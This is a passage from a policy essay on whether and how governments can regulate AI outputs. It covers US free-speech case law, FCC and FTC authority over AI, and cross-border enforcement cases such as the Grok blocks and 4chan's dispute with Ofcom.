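Several laws together can still leave gaps. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a platform or broadcaster that only transmits other people's AI content is not a deployer. The Commission encourages such companies to preserve the marks on that content, but the AI Act doesn't require it, so a label can be lost before it reaches the viewer without the transmitter breaking the Act. The Act's duty to label AI text does not cover a chatbot reply that only the user sees, though the provider must still mark the output and make clear that it comes from a machine. In India, the synthetic content rules don't cover an AI-written false news story, so a platform has only its older duties on unlawful text.

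Supporters of separate law can fairly reply that overlap is usually less harmful than a gap. Two laws against the same fake create some extra legal work for companies, but a missing law leaves the victim with nobody to complain to, as happened with standalone Grok in Britain. Governments can also coordinate the work. In the EU, the Commission enforces both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, and for AI inside those platforms it starts from the risk assessments they already prepare. China's regulators issued the labelling measures jointly.

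The reply is strongest for duties that older law never contained. No broadcasting code requires a hidden mark in a file, and no film board tests an AI generator before its public release, so rules on these things duplicate very little. The reply is much weaker for banned topics and removal deadlines. India changed its deadlines by amending existing rules, and a special law for AI outputs would have added nothing.

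## The case against giving content regulators authority over AI outputs

People who would extend existing content law to AI outputs and people who want separate rules both think a public body should have power over what models generate. A third group disagrees, mostly on the basis of American law. It argues that an agency has only the powers its statute grants, so a broadcasting regulator can't take charge of chatbots just because they now do some of what television did. It also argues that controlling a model's outputs means controlling speech, which the First Amendment largely bars the government from doing.

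A legislature can answer the argument about statutory power by passing a law, as Britain's Parliament has begun to do, but in the United States no ordinary law can answer the argument about speech. Together, the two arguments explain why American regulators never extended their authority to what streaming services show, as regulators in Britain, India and Turkey did.

### How American film censorship ended

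In 1913 Ohio set up a board that had to approve every film before anyone showed it in the state. The board could pass only films it judged moral, educational, or amusing and harmless. A distributor sued, and in *Mutual Film* (1915) the Supreme Court sided with Ohio. The justices held that showing films was "a business, pure and simple" and not part of the press. State and city censors relied on that ruling for nearly forty years.

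The Court changed its mind in *Burstyn* (1952). New York had licensed Roberto Rossellini's *The Miracle*, about a peasant woman who believes Saint Joseph is the father of her child, and then withdrawn the licence because officials found the film sacrilegious. The Court ruled that the First Amendment protects films even though companies make them for profit, and that a state may not shield religions from views they dislike.

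*Burstyn* did not abolish prior certification, and in 1961 the Court still let Chicago inspect films in advance. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) weakened the censors more in practice by requiring them to prove that a film was unprotected, and to promptly approve it or go to court. Few boards could work under those conditions, and the last state board, Maryland's, closed in 1981.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three American groups that campaign for free expression, cite both *Burstyn* and *Freedman* in a filing on AI. They argue that the basic principles of free speech do not change when a new medium appears, and that a restraint imposed before anyone speaks is the worst kind because nobody sees what it suppressed. By their reasoning, an American version of China's test, which requires a chatbot's answers on political questions to satisfy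 officials before release, would almost certainly fail in court.

### Why broadcasting was different, and the internet was not

American broadcasters have less free-speech protection than newspapers. The law forbids the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses them, to censor them, but the FCC long required them to cover public issues fairly. In the 1960s it ordered a Pennsylvania radio station to give free airtime to a writer whom a preacher had attacked on the air. The Supreme Court upheld the order in *Red Lion* (1969), reasoning that because far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, the government could require licence holders to share theirs. Five years later the Court struck down a Florida law that gave election candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers.

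The Court added a second reason in *Pacifica* (1978). At two in the afternoon, a New York radio station had played a comedian's routine about swear words, and a man who heard it with his young son complained. The justices ruled five to four that the FCC could penalise such broadcasts when children were likely to be listening. The majority reasoned that radio and television can expose people at home to material they did not choose, and that even a child too young to read can understand broadcasts.

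In the Communications Decency Act of 1996, Congress made it a crime to show children indecent material over the internet. The Supreme Court struck down most of the Act's indecency provisions in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). It found that the internet was not a scarce resource, that people seldom came across indecent material there by accident, and that the law would keep adults from material they had a right to see.

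The scarcity argument does not work for chatbots either, since one company's model takes no frequency away from another's. A chatbot also does not enter the home uninvited in the way the *Pacifica* justices meant, because it responds to a request. Young children can easily use one, though, especially by voice. The argument in *Pacifica* about children's access could therefore still support rules for children, but *Reno* makes it a weak basis for rules that also bind adults.

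### How far the FCC stretched its authority over cable

In the 1960s the FCC began regulating cable television, which its statute did not mention. Cable companies were bringing distant television stations into cities that already had their own, and the FCC restricted this to protect local broadcasters. In *Southwestern Cable* (1968), a case about systems that carried Los Angeles stations to San Diego, the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's authority over cable, but only where the rules were "reasonably ancillary" to its duty to regulate broadcasting.

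This ancillary authority let the FCC regulate an unlicensed medium by linking it to a licensed one. The FCC then required larger cable systems to produce their own programmes, and the Supreme Court narrowly upheld the rule in the first *Midwest Video* case (1972). Chief Justice Burger cast the deciding vote but warned that the rule "strains the outer limits" of the agency's power. In 1977 an appeals court threw out rules that kept many films off pay cable, finding that the FCC lacked the authority and that the rules restricted speech. In the second *Midwest Video* case (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring cable systems to open channels to the public, because it treated cable companies as common carriers that must carry anyone's message.

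Congress gave the FCC express powers over cable in 1984, but courts later kept the agency's ancillary authority narrow. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* describes two of these rulings. In one, the court would not let the FCC make broadcasters provide spoken descriptions for blind viewers, because that would have required them to create specific content. In the other, the court would not let the FCC require anti-copying technology in television sets, because the agency's authority did not extend to what happens after a transmission arrives.

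Streaming services need neither a broadcast licence nor a cable franchise, so to regulate them the FCC would have needed a new statute or another broad reading of its ancillary authority. In 2014 it proposed treating internet services that sell scheduled channels somewhat like cable companies, but it never adopted the rule, which would not have covered catalogues like Netflix's. A 2010 law requires captions on online video already shown with captions on television. The FCC enforces that requirement, but it has no standards code for streaming, and Congress has not asked it to write one.

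This difference was central to a dispute in February 2026. Under the equal-time rule, a station that gives airtime to an election candidate must offer comparable time to rivals, with exceptions such as genuine news interviews. In January the FCC had warned talk shows not to assume that they qualified for the exception. Stephen Colbert then told viewers of *The Late Show* that CBS lawyers had kept an interview with James Talarico, a Texas Democrat running for the Senate, off the broadcast. CBS replied that it had not forbidden the interview but had only advised that airing it might entitle Talarico's rivals to time, and that the show had chosen to put it on YouTube. The equal-time rule does not apply to YouTube.

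Opponents of wider FCC powers see such disputes as a warning that a licensing agency can pressure broadcasters without issuing an order. Democratic senators criticised the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, for pressing ABC's affiliated stations to drop another talk-show host, Jimmy Kimmel. Law360's *Sen. Blumenthal Demands FCC Response To Inquiries* reports a senator's complaint that the agency's investigations of broadcasters have chilled free speech. AI companies have no broadcast licences to lose, and people in the third camp don't want regulators to gain similar leverage over them.

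### Using the FCC to remove state AI rules

The Trump administration has nevertheless tried to involve the FCC in AI. It wants the agency to override state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome, which is the opposite of the British government's aim. Congress had already declined to override such laws when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. In its AI Action Plan later that month, the administration asked the FCC to examine whether state AI laws interfered with the agency's duties. In September the agency asked, in an inquiry about building telephone and broadband lines, whether state limits on AI might effectively prevent companies from providing telecommunications services.

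On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the FCC must open a proceeding within 90 days of that list to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. At a Senate hearing six days after the order, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the agency would open the proceeding and was "open-minded" about the result. FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order* (2025) reports that Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, called the FCC's authority very dubious because Congress had passed no AI framework for it to apply.

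Gomez's doubt comes from a limit on preemption, which lets a federal agency override state law only where Congress has given it power to regulate. Public Knowledge points to the FCC's experience with broadband. In 2018 the agency gave up most of its authority over broadband providers and tried to bar states from regulating them instead, but courts held that it could not preempt what it no longer regulated. Carr has relied on section 253 of the Communications Act, which he says lets the FCC act when states obstruct "modern infrastructure", but the section protects companies' ability to provide a telecommunications service. A chatbot does not provide one, and broadband no longer counts as one either.

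A bipartisan group of 23 attorneys general, from 22 states and the District of Columbia, made similar objections in December 2025, which Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption Rule* summarises. Their states' laws cover deepfakes, rents set by AI, new kinds of scam, and telling consumers when they are talking to a machine, among other things. The attorneys general argued that these laws have nothing to do with who may build or run a telephone network, and they asked the FCC to leave the question to Congress. The California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) adds the procedural objection that the inquiry was too vague to support any later rule. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) repeated its own objections in January in a separate proceeding on wireless networks,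 where the FCC had already proposed the same idea.

The proceeding the order called for then stalled. Commerce missed its deadline of 11 March 2026, and Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) notes that the FCC could not begin until it had the list. On 22 June the lawyer Andy Jung wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) that there was still no list and that the FCC was "in limbo". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on 29 November, names the executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed statement from another agency, but no FCC rule, as the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year.

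The FCC does regulate AI where it has a clear statutory basis. Federal law bans most automated calls to mobile phones without consent, and in 2024 the FCC ruled that this covers AI-generated voices. The ruling came soon after thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the primary. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency was considering a conservative group's request to let political organisations make such calls without consent, including with AI voices. The FCC's power over these calls is narrow and was granted by Congress, which is how the third group thinks regulation of a new technology should work.

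Preemption by the FCC is hard to reconcile with a belief in limited government. To strike down a state's AI law, the agency would have to persuade a court that it has the authority to regulate AI. A later commission could use that precedent to impose duties on AI companies that Carr would never support. People who dislike both state AI laws and federal content regulation therefore have good reason to want Congress to decide. Jung, whose organisation TechFreedom is generally sceptical of technology regulation, takes roughly that position and calls Congress the only branch with the authority for broad preemption. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is much narrower than the executive order. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave state protections for minors in place.

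### The FTC and "distorted" outputs

The executive order also gave a task to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, which did produce a document. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Section 5 of its statute has long let the agency stop businesses from deceiving customers. The draft applies this power to AI companies that steer their models towards undisclosed ideological aims.

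Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the argument that AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the answers users ask for, so a company that secretly trains its model to slant factual answers may be deceiving them. One example is slanting answers to correct what the company sees as historical injustice. Ordinary mistakes caused by the technology's limits don't count as deception. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but the disclosure must be prominent and lasting, and a line in the terms of service may not be enough.

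In the draft, the FTC also argues that a company can't defend distorting its model's answers by saying a state law required it, and that federal law may override such state laws. Its example is Colorado's AI Act, which originally tried to stop AI systems from producing discriminatory outcomes in decisions such as hiring. xAI, which develops Grok, sued to block the Act in April, and the Justice Department joined the case. In May, before any court had ruled on those claims, Colorado replaced the Act with a weaker version based on notices to consumers. The FTC still listed the revised law as a concern.

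The groups that cited *Burstyn* were opposing this draft. They ask readers to imagine an agency telling newspapers that, because they promise the truth, they must either change their editing or print a warning about their ideology. The groups say most Americans would call that censorship, and they see no difference when the publisher is an AI company. They add that the draft singles out ideas on one side of a political argument, such as "equity", and that a future commission could use the same power against models' answers on climate change or vaccines. They also argue that the draft could not preempt state law, because a policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, and the draft identifies no state law that requires deception.

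The FTC can reasonably argue that a company misleads its customers if it advertises a neutral assistant and secretly builds a partisan one, and the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. But to prove the case, the agency would have to decide which answers were slanted, and an official ruling on the correct answer to a political question is close to what an impartiality code requires. The proposed AI statement comes from a government that says it wants fewer AI rules, which gives some support to the fear that whoever holds office will use power over outputs to serve their own interests. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares it with the FTC's 1978 proposal to limit television advertisements for sugary food during children's programmes. Critics mocked the agency as a "national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers. By late November 2026, the AI statement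 was still only a proposal.

### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

These objections are much stronger if the US Constitution protects chatbot output. In *AI + 1A*, the lawyer Corbin Barthold (2026) gives two reasons to think it does: Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and AI companies make expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's aims and design its guardrails.

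People's right to receive information does not depend on whether the AI system providing it has rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, without deciding whether the foreign senders had any. Barthold made the same point at a September 2026 panel, saying that Aristotle has no First Amendment rights but Americans have a right to read him (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026). Sunstein (2024) likewise argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that although AI is not human, restrictions on it can raise serious constitutional problems if they affect human speakers, listeners or readers.

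The argument from companies' choices rests on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in protected expression when they choose and arrange other people's posts. This argument is weaker than the one from users' right to read, because a company decides how its model should generally behave but doesn't choose each answer, and may be appalled by some of them. Justice Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody*, suggesting that protection might be weaker where a company hands its decisions to an AI tool. The user's right to read an answer doesn't depend on whether the company meant it.

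Courts have so far said little about whether the First Amendment protects AI outputs. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, writes that the first court to consider the question "punted". In that case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with a companion chatbot. In May 2025 the judge declined to dismiss most of the case, writing that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She did allow the company to argue on behalf of its users' right to receive that output. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. Lyons thinks that many chatbot outputs are protected speech and that courts should say so.

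Courts may have to answer this question in other cases. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and she disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools. In *strict scrutiny*, a series of posts on the news site Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis condemn such tools but consider the law so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. The EU's new ban on these tools is not subject to any equivalent of the First Amendment.

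### Protecting people without a content regulator

Opponents of output regulation generally accept that AI companies should be subject to the law. The three groups agree that the FTC may police what AI companies promise, how they bill customers and what they do with personal data. The agency has already acted against a company that exaggerated the accuracy of its AI-text detector, another that sold a chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer, and a third that overstated what its AI weapons scanner could find. In each case it judged an advertising claim that it could test, without needing an opinion about what the product should say. The groups would also accept some factual disclosure rules, such as a requirement that companies publish the standing instructions they give their models.

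Private lawsuits can deal with some harmful outputs after the fact. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim against OpenAI over a false statement that he had embezzled money, partly because the journalist who received it had not believed it. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses a similar suit against Google by the activist Robby Starbuck. A public figure who sues for libel must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That standard is hard to apply when a model produced the statement and no employee saw it. Lawsuits are also slow and can end, as *Garcia* did, without establishing a rule.

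The case against giving regulators this authority is harder to make when the aim is to protect children. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, but in June 2025 it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. Age checks on chatbots that produce sexual material would therefore probably survive a legal challenge. Since January 2026, California has also required companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. A court would more easily uphold the reminder, which states a plain fact, than a general ban on "harmful" conversation.

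The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, a duty the FTC enforces. The Act shows that Congress can give an agency limited power over a defined kind of harmful material without creating a broadcasting code for the internet. Some civil liberties groups still worry that platforms will remove lawful pictures to be safe. The Act, like Britain's Online Safety Act before any extension to chatbots, also does little about an image that someone generates but never shares.

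At the September panel, Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that chatbots clearly involve users' free speech rights, but that those rights have always had limits. She expects the difficult disputes to be about which restrictions are allowed and whether responsibility falls on the model's developer, the company that deploys it or the designer of its safety rules. Megan Iorio of EPIC, which opposes the federal attempts to override state AI laws, said that some of what developers do is expressive but much is not. If courts accept that distinction, they could uphold duties on testing, age checks and product design while rejecting official judgments about a model's opinions. American law would then permit much of what Britain plans for illegal AI content, but not an accuracy or impartiality code like the one Ofcom is writing for Netflix.

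## Whether location puts an AI service beyond a regulator's reach

The First Amendment limits American agencies but not foreign ones. Even if no official in Washington could order an American AI company to change its answers, the company would still have users in Jakarta and London, whose governments have their own laws. The three camps first disagree about whether those governments can enforce their laws against it. People who want to extend existing content law and people who want separate AI law both assume that a foreign provider will usually obey. Opponents often reply that it won't, or that a government can force it to obey only by blocking a service its own citizens want to use.

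### The argument over borders

Lawyers debated the same question about the internet in the 1990s. In *Law and Borders* (1996), David Johnson and David Post gave four reasons why law normally follows territory. A government has physical power over people inside its borders, most acts have their effects nearby, the people who live under a law have a claim to make it, and travellers who cross a border have notice that different rules apply. Johnson and Post argued that the internet weakens all four. A website is available everywhere at once, so no country has a much better claim to regulate it than any other. They concluded that governments should mostly treat the online world as a separate place and let the people who run and use online services make the rules.

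Jack Goldsmith, a law professor, argued in 1998, and again with Tim Wu in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), that a government can put pressure on internet providers, search engines and payment firms even when the speaker is abroad, because those companies have offices, cables, bank accounts or staff in its territory. The book begins with a French court's order in 2000 that Yahoo keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo answered that it couldn't tell where its users were. Experts told the court that Yahoo could identify roughly 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and close to 90% if it also asked people to declare their nationality. Yahoo had a French subsidiary with assets to lose, and in early 2001 Yahoo removed Nazi items from its auctions altogether.

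Goldsmith and Wu thought such control was always incomplete, but that a law works well enough if it makes forbidden material so hard to find that most people don't bother. Johnson and Post were right that a determined person can usually get past a border online, but that matters less if few people are determined. For AI, it therefore helps to know what a provider needs from the country where its users live, and how hard people will try to keep using a service that their government has blocked.

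### Pirate ships and channels from abroad

At Easter 1964 Radio Caroline began playing pop music from a ship off the Suffolk coast, just outside British territorial waters, which then extended three miles. The BBC had a legal monopoly on radio in Britain and played little pop. Other stations followed, on ships and on abandoned wartime forts, and soon had millions of listeners.

Parliament responded with the Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967, which mostly targeted the people who supported the foreign ships rather than the ships themselves. Anyone in Britain who supplied a ship with equipment or food, carried people or goods to it, gave it recordings or bought advertising on it risked up to two years in prison. The Act also applied to British subjects who worked on board. It took effect in mid-August 1967, and by then every large station except Caroline had closed. Caroline moved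 its supply base to the Netherlands and lasted until March 1968, when a Dutch company towed away its two ships over unpaid bills. Meanwhile the BBC had opened its own pop station, Radio 1, and hired many of the pirates' presenters.

Caroline later returned and broadcast from the sea, with interruptions, until 1990, but the Act did remove most of the other stations, for two reasons relevant to AI. A ship needs fuel, food and money every week, and Britain could cut these off. Listeners also soon had a legal station that played similar music.

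Television companies tried a similar move by setting up in one European state to serve another. TV10 was a Luxembourg company that made programmes for Dutch viewers. The Dutch media authority refused it a place on Dutch cable networks, arguing that it had gone to Luxembourg to avoid the rules for domestic broadcasters. In 1994 the European Union's Court of Justice sided with the authority, holding that a state may treat a foreign channel as domestic if the channel aims wholly or mainly at that state and settled abroad to avoid its rules.

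The Court read this exception narrowly once the EU's country-of-origin principle was in operation. In 1997 it considered VT4, a channel for Flemish viewers run by a company established in London. It held that a broadcaster with several offices belongs to the state where its activities are centred, and that VT4 could be British even though its audience was exclusively Flemish. In 2023 the Court applied similar reasoning to platforms, after the Irish subsidiaries of Google, Meta and TikTok challenged an Austrian law requiring large platforms to run complaint procedures for illegal posts. It ruled that a state may not impose such general obligations on a whole category of online services based elsewhere in the EU.

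Location therefore still protects broadcasters and platforms inside the EU, but it protects AI companies less. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a system on the EU market, wherever they are established, so moving to Luxembourg or California doesn't remove the duties to label and mark AI outputs.

### Blocking Grok

Governments in Southeast Asia tested their power over a foreign AI company in January 2026, when people were using Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026) reported that they were the first countries to do so. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January.

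The three governments acted without waiting for an AI law. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, a commentary for a Singapore research institute, points out that all three had blocked websites before, over things like pornography and gambling, so they had the statutes and experience to act within days. Trajano doubts that religious conservatism explains the bans, since other conservative countries faced the same pictures and did less.

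Malaysia wrote to X before restricting access to the chatbot. According to the state news agency Bernama, X's replies of 7 and 9 January dealt mainly with the tools that let users report a picture. The Malaysian regulator thought this failed to address the risk, which it attributed to how the company had designed and run the chatbot. It said access would stay restricted until X had effective safeguards, especially for women and children.

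The Guardian found that week that people in both countries could still use Grok despite the blocks. Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said the restriction covered Grok but not X as a whole (Bernama, 2026), although people also use Grok inside X. There seems to be no public count of how many people kept using it, so it is unclear whether the blocks stopped most use or very little.

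The company nevertheless changed its product. On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including paying subscribers. In a statement quoted by DW, it also said it would use people's location to stop them generating pictures of real people in underwear or bikinis where that is illegal. The first change applied worldwide, so it also restricted the tool in countries that had taken no action. The change can't be attributed to the blocks alone, because Ofcom had opened its own investigation two days earlier and other governments were also complaining.

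Malaysia restored access on 23 January, two days after officials met X's representatives. According to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026), the regulator relied on X's explanations and "initial confirmation" that the safeguards were in place. Indonesia began a conditional restoration around 1 February, based on a letter in which X promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features and a procedure for handling incidents. A ministry official says in *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, from the state news agency ANTARA, that his staff will check the measures and block Grok again if X breaks its promises. Both governments had forced a foreign company to negotiate within two weeks, but at that stage they had obtained mostly promises. Independent tests of Grok in both countries would be needed to find out how well X kept them.

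At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, which is not a content regulator, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy information and a question about age. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, daily search and network data showed a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing blocks.

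Programmers are better than most users at getting round a restriction, so the whole population probably adapted more slowly. Italy's order seems to have kept many motivated people away from ChatGPT for only a few days, but OpenAI still changed its service because it wanted to operate openly in Italy. A block can therefore change a company's behaviour even when many users get round it, though people arguing about borders tend to treat the effects on companies and users as one.

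### A website that refused to pay

The message board 4chan has much less to lose abroad. It says it has no staff, equipment or operations outside the United States. But it told advertisers that it had more than 20 million visitors a month and that over 7% of its users were British, which would be about 1.4 million people. Ofcom relied on those figures to bring the site under the Online Safety Act, according to the court opinion in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026).

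In April 2025 Ofcom demanded 4chan's assessment of the risk from illegal content. The site invoked the First Amendment and did not provide the assessment. Ofcom fined it £20,000 that October, plus daily penalties that reached a total of £6,000, and a further £520,000 in March 2026. Most of the £520,000 was for failing to check the ages of people who could see pornography on the site.

4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). American law gives foreign governments and their agencies immunity from most lawsuits, and the judge found that Ofcom had been regulating, not doing business. He left open whether Ofcom's demands violated the First Amendment and whether it could collect its fines in the United States.

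On collection, he wrote that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties at all. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, treats this as a victory. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer and so not a neutral source, but Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, came close to agreeing when she told a House of Commons committee in October that foreign courts might at some point mean "we won't be able to recover that money".

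Defiance on this scale is unusual, though. Byrne himself writes that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. Many others complied or left the British market. Ofcom (2026) reports that a pornography provider introduced age checks as the regulator fined it £730,000. By March 2026 nearly 80% of the hundred most popular pornography sites in Britain had such checks, according to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026). Four file-sharing services blocked British visitors instead of adopting safety measures, and Ofcom closed its cases against them (MLex's *Ofcom fines 4chan under Online Safety Act, closes cases* (2025)). Among the providers that have not paid their fines, four have blocked British users and three carry on as before, according to the political site Guido Fawkes, quoted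 in Tsai's *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (2026).

From a regulator's point of view, a foreign site that blocks British visitors has mostly solved the problem, but the regulator may have little power over the site after that. Reports link a suicide forum based in the United States to more than 130 deaths in Britain. Ofcom fined its provider £950,000 in May 2026, and the forum then tightened its block on British visitors until few could enter without disguising their location. It did not pay the fine. In July Ofcom announced that it had no legal route left. The Online Safety Act only concerns people in Britain, a court can order internet providers to block a site only while a breach continues, and an unpaid fine doesn't count as a breach for this purpose. Major search engines have removed their links to the forum, but if it drops its own block, Ofcom has to start again.

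Griffiths has since given a House of Lords committee several suggested changes. One would let Ofcom obtain a court order in advance, to cover a site that has withdrawn but could easily return. Another would allow a block for non-payment alone, and a third would make clear that one order can extend to copies of a banned site. Byrne expects Ofcom to seek quicker blocking powers too, and objects that Parliament rejected them when it passed the Act. His own remedy is American legislation. Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would strip foreign regulators of their immunity and let Americans sue them in federal court. If either became law, an American address would protect a company from foreign regulators much better than it does now.

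The large technology companies Meta, TikTok and X also objected to Ofcom's demands for information, but they brought their challenge in the High Court in Britain. Ofcom had asked them for detailed figures on moderation and on how many users had seen harmful content. The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026) reports that they lost on 30 October. The companies behind the popular chatbots are much more like these three than like 4chan.

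### Where users go when a rule takes effect

Age checks on pornography provide the best evidence of how many people avoid a rule rather than comply with it, because researchers can compare places with and without them. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, David Lang and colleagues (2025) compared Google searches in each American state that had passed such a law with a weighted mixture of states without one, chosen to match its earlier search patterns. They fixed their method before looking at the results. Three months after a law took effect, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, and searches for the largest site that didn't comply had risen by 48%. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, had risen by 24%.

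Each percentage is relative to a different starting point, and the sites were not equally popular, so the figures don't show that half the audience switched sites. The researchers thought that total consumption had probably fallen somewhat, and that people had adapted mostly by switching to sites without checks. Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits, and the data don't distinguish adults who disliked showing an identity document from the children the laws were meant to protect. In most of these states, the largest site "complied" by blocking everyone.

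VPN use jumped similarly in Britain when age checks became compulsory in July 2025. According to Ofcom, the number of people using VPN apps each day rose from about 650,000 to more than 1.4 million by mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November, a lasting increase of roughly 250,000. Ofcom's March 2026 figures show that pornography sites that had introduced checks averaged more than seven million visitors a day from Britain. The comparison is rough, because people use VPNs for many reasons and someone who hides their location may not appear in the British total. Still, it suggests that most visitors stayed with services that follow the rules, and that the initial rush exaggerated how many would permanently avoid the checks.

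Both studies suggest that non-compliant competitors are a larger problem than technical evasion. Whether this carries over to chatbots depends on how good the competitors are. One pornography site is a fairly close substitute for another, so users lose little by switching. People who use a leading chatbot for homework or office work might lose a lot by moving to an obscure one with no rules, but someone who wants a sexual picture of a classmate would lose almost nothing. That is the use governments most want to stop. Trajano makes the related point that the Grok bans could drive harmful content into less regulated places.

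### Models with no provider

So far, regulators have always had a company to fine, block or negotiate with. With an open-weight model they may not, because the developer cannot suspend accounts, adjust filters or recall the copies people have downloaded. People can also retrain the model not to refuse requests, then share the altered version.

The pirate radio ships are a poor guide to downloaded AI models. Britain could cut off the ships' advertising and the supplies they needed every week, but a downloaded model needs only electricity. Johnson and Post's argument therefore fits downloaded models better than it fitted Yahoo.

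Governments can still regulate three groups around the model. They can punish users, as Britain now does when someone makes an intimate image of an adult without consent, though the police first have to learn of the image. They can punish people who supply tools built for abuse, as Britain also does, in an approach much like that of the 1967 Act. They can also impose duties on developers before they publish anything. The EU's AI Act exempts much open-source software, but not from its bans or transparency duties, so the new ban on systems that make sexual fakes can apply to a freely published model. However, a developer who publishes anonymously or from an uncooperative country is as hard to reach as 4chan.

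Intermediaries matter because people have to find models somewhere. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins et al., 2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants on public model-sharing sites that were made to produce images of particular people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Most were on Civitai, an American site for sharing image models. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, and that July it blocked British visitors because of the Online Safety Act. Civitai therefore responded to the same pressures as any other business. But its decisions did not affect copies that people already had, and other sites could host the same files.

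App stores are a second point of control. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found about a hundred "nudification" apps in Apple's and Google's stores, and both companies then removed some of them. These apps matter because most people who would make fake nudes don't know how to run a model themselves. The stores' rules already banned such apps, so a regulator would mainly need to make Apple and Google enforce those rules.

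A regulator might also act through cloud firms. The largest open-weight language models need far more memory than a home computer has, so people usually reach them through a company that runs them on rented servers. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, published a study of its traffic with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in December 2025. Open-weight models handled about a third of the text by late 2025, and more than half of their share was role-play, which includes much of the fiction and companionship that content regulators worry about. All of this use went through at least one company that a government could identify. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so its figures are weak evidence about the general public, and they exclude models that people run at home.

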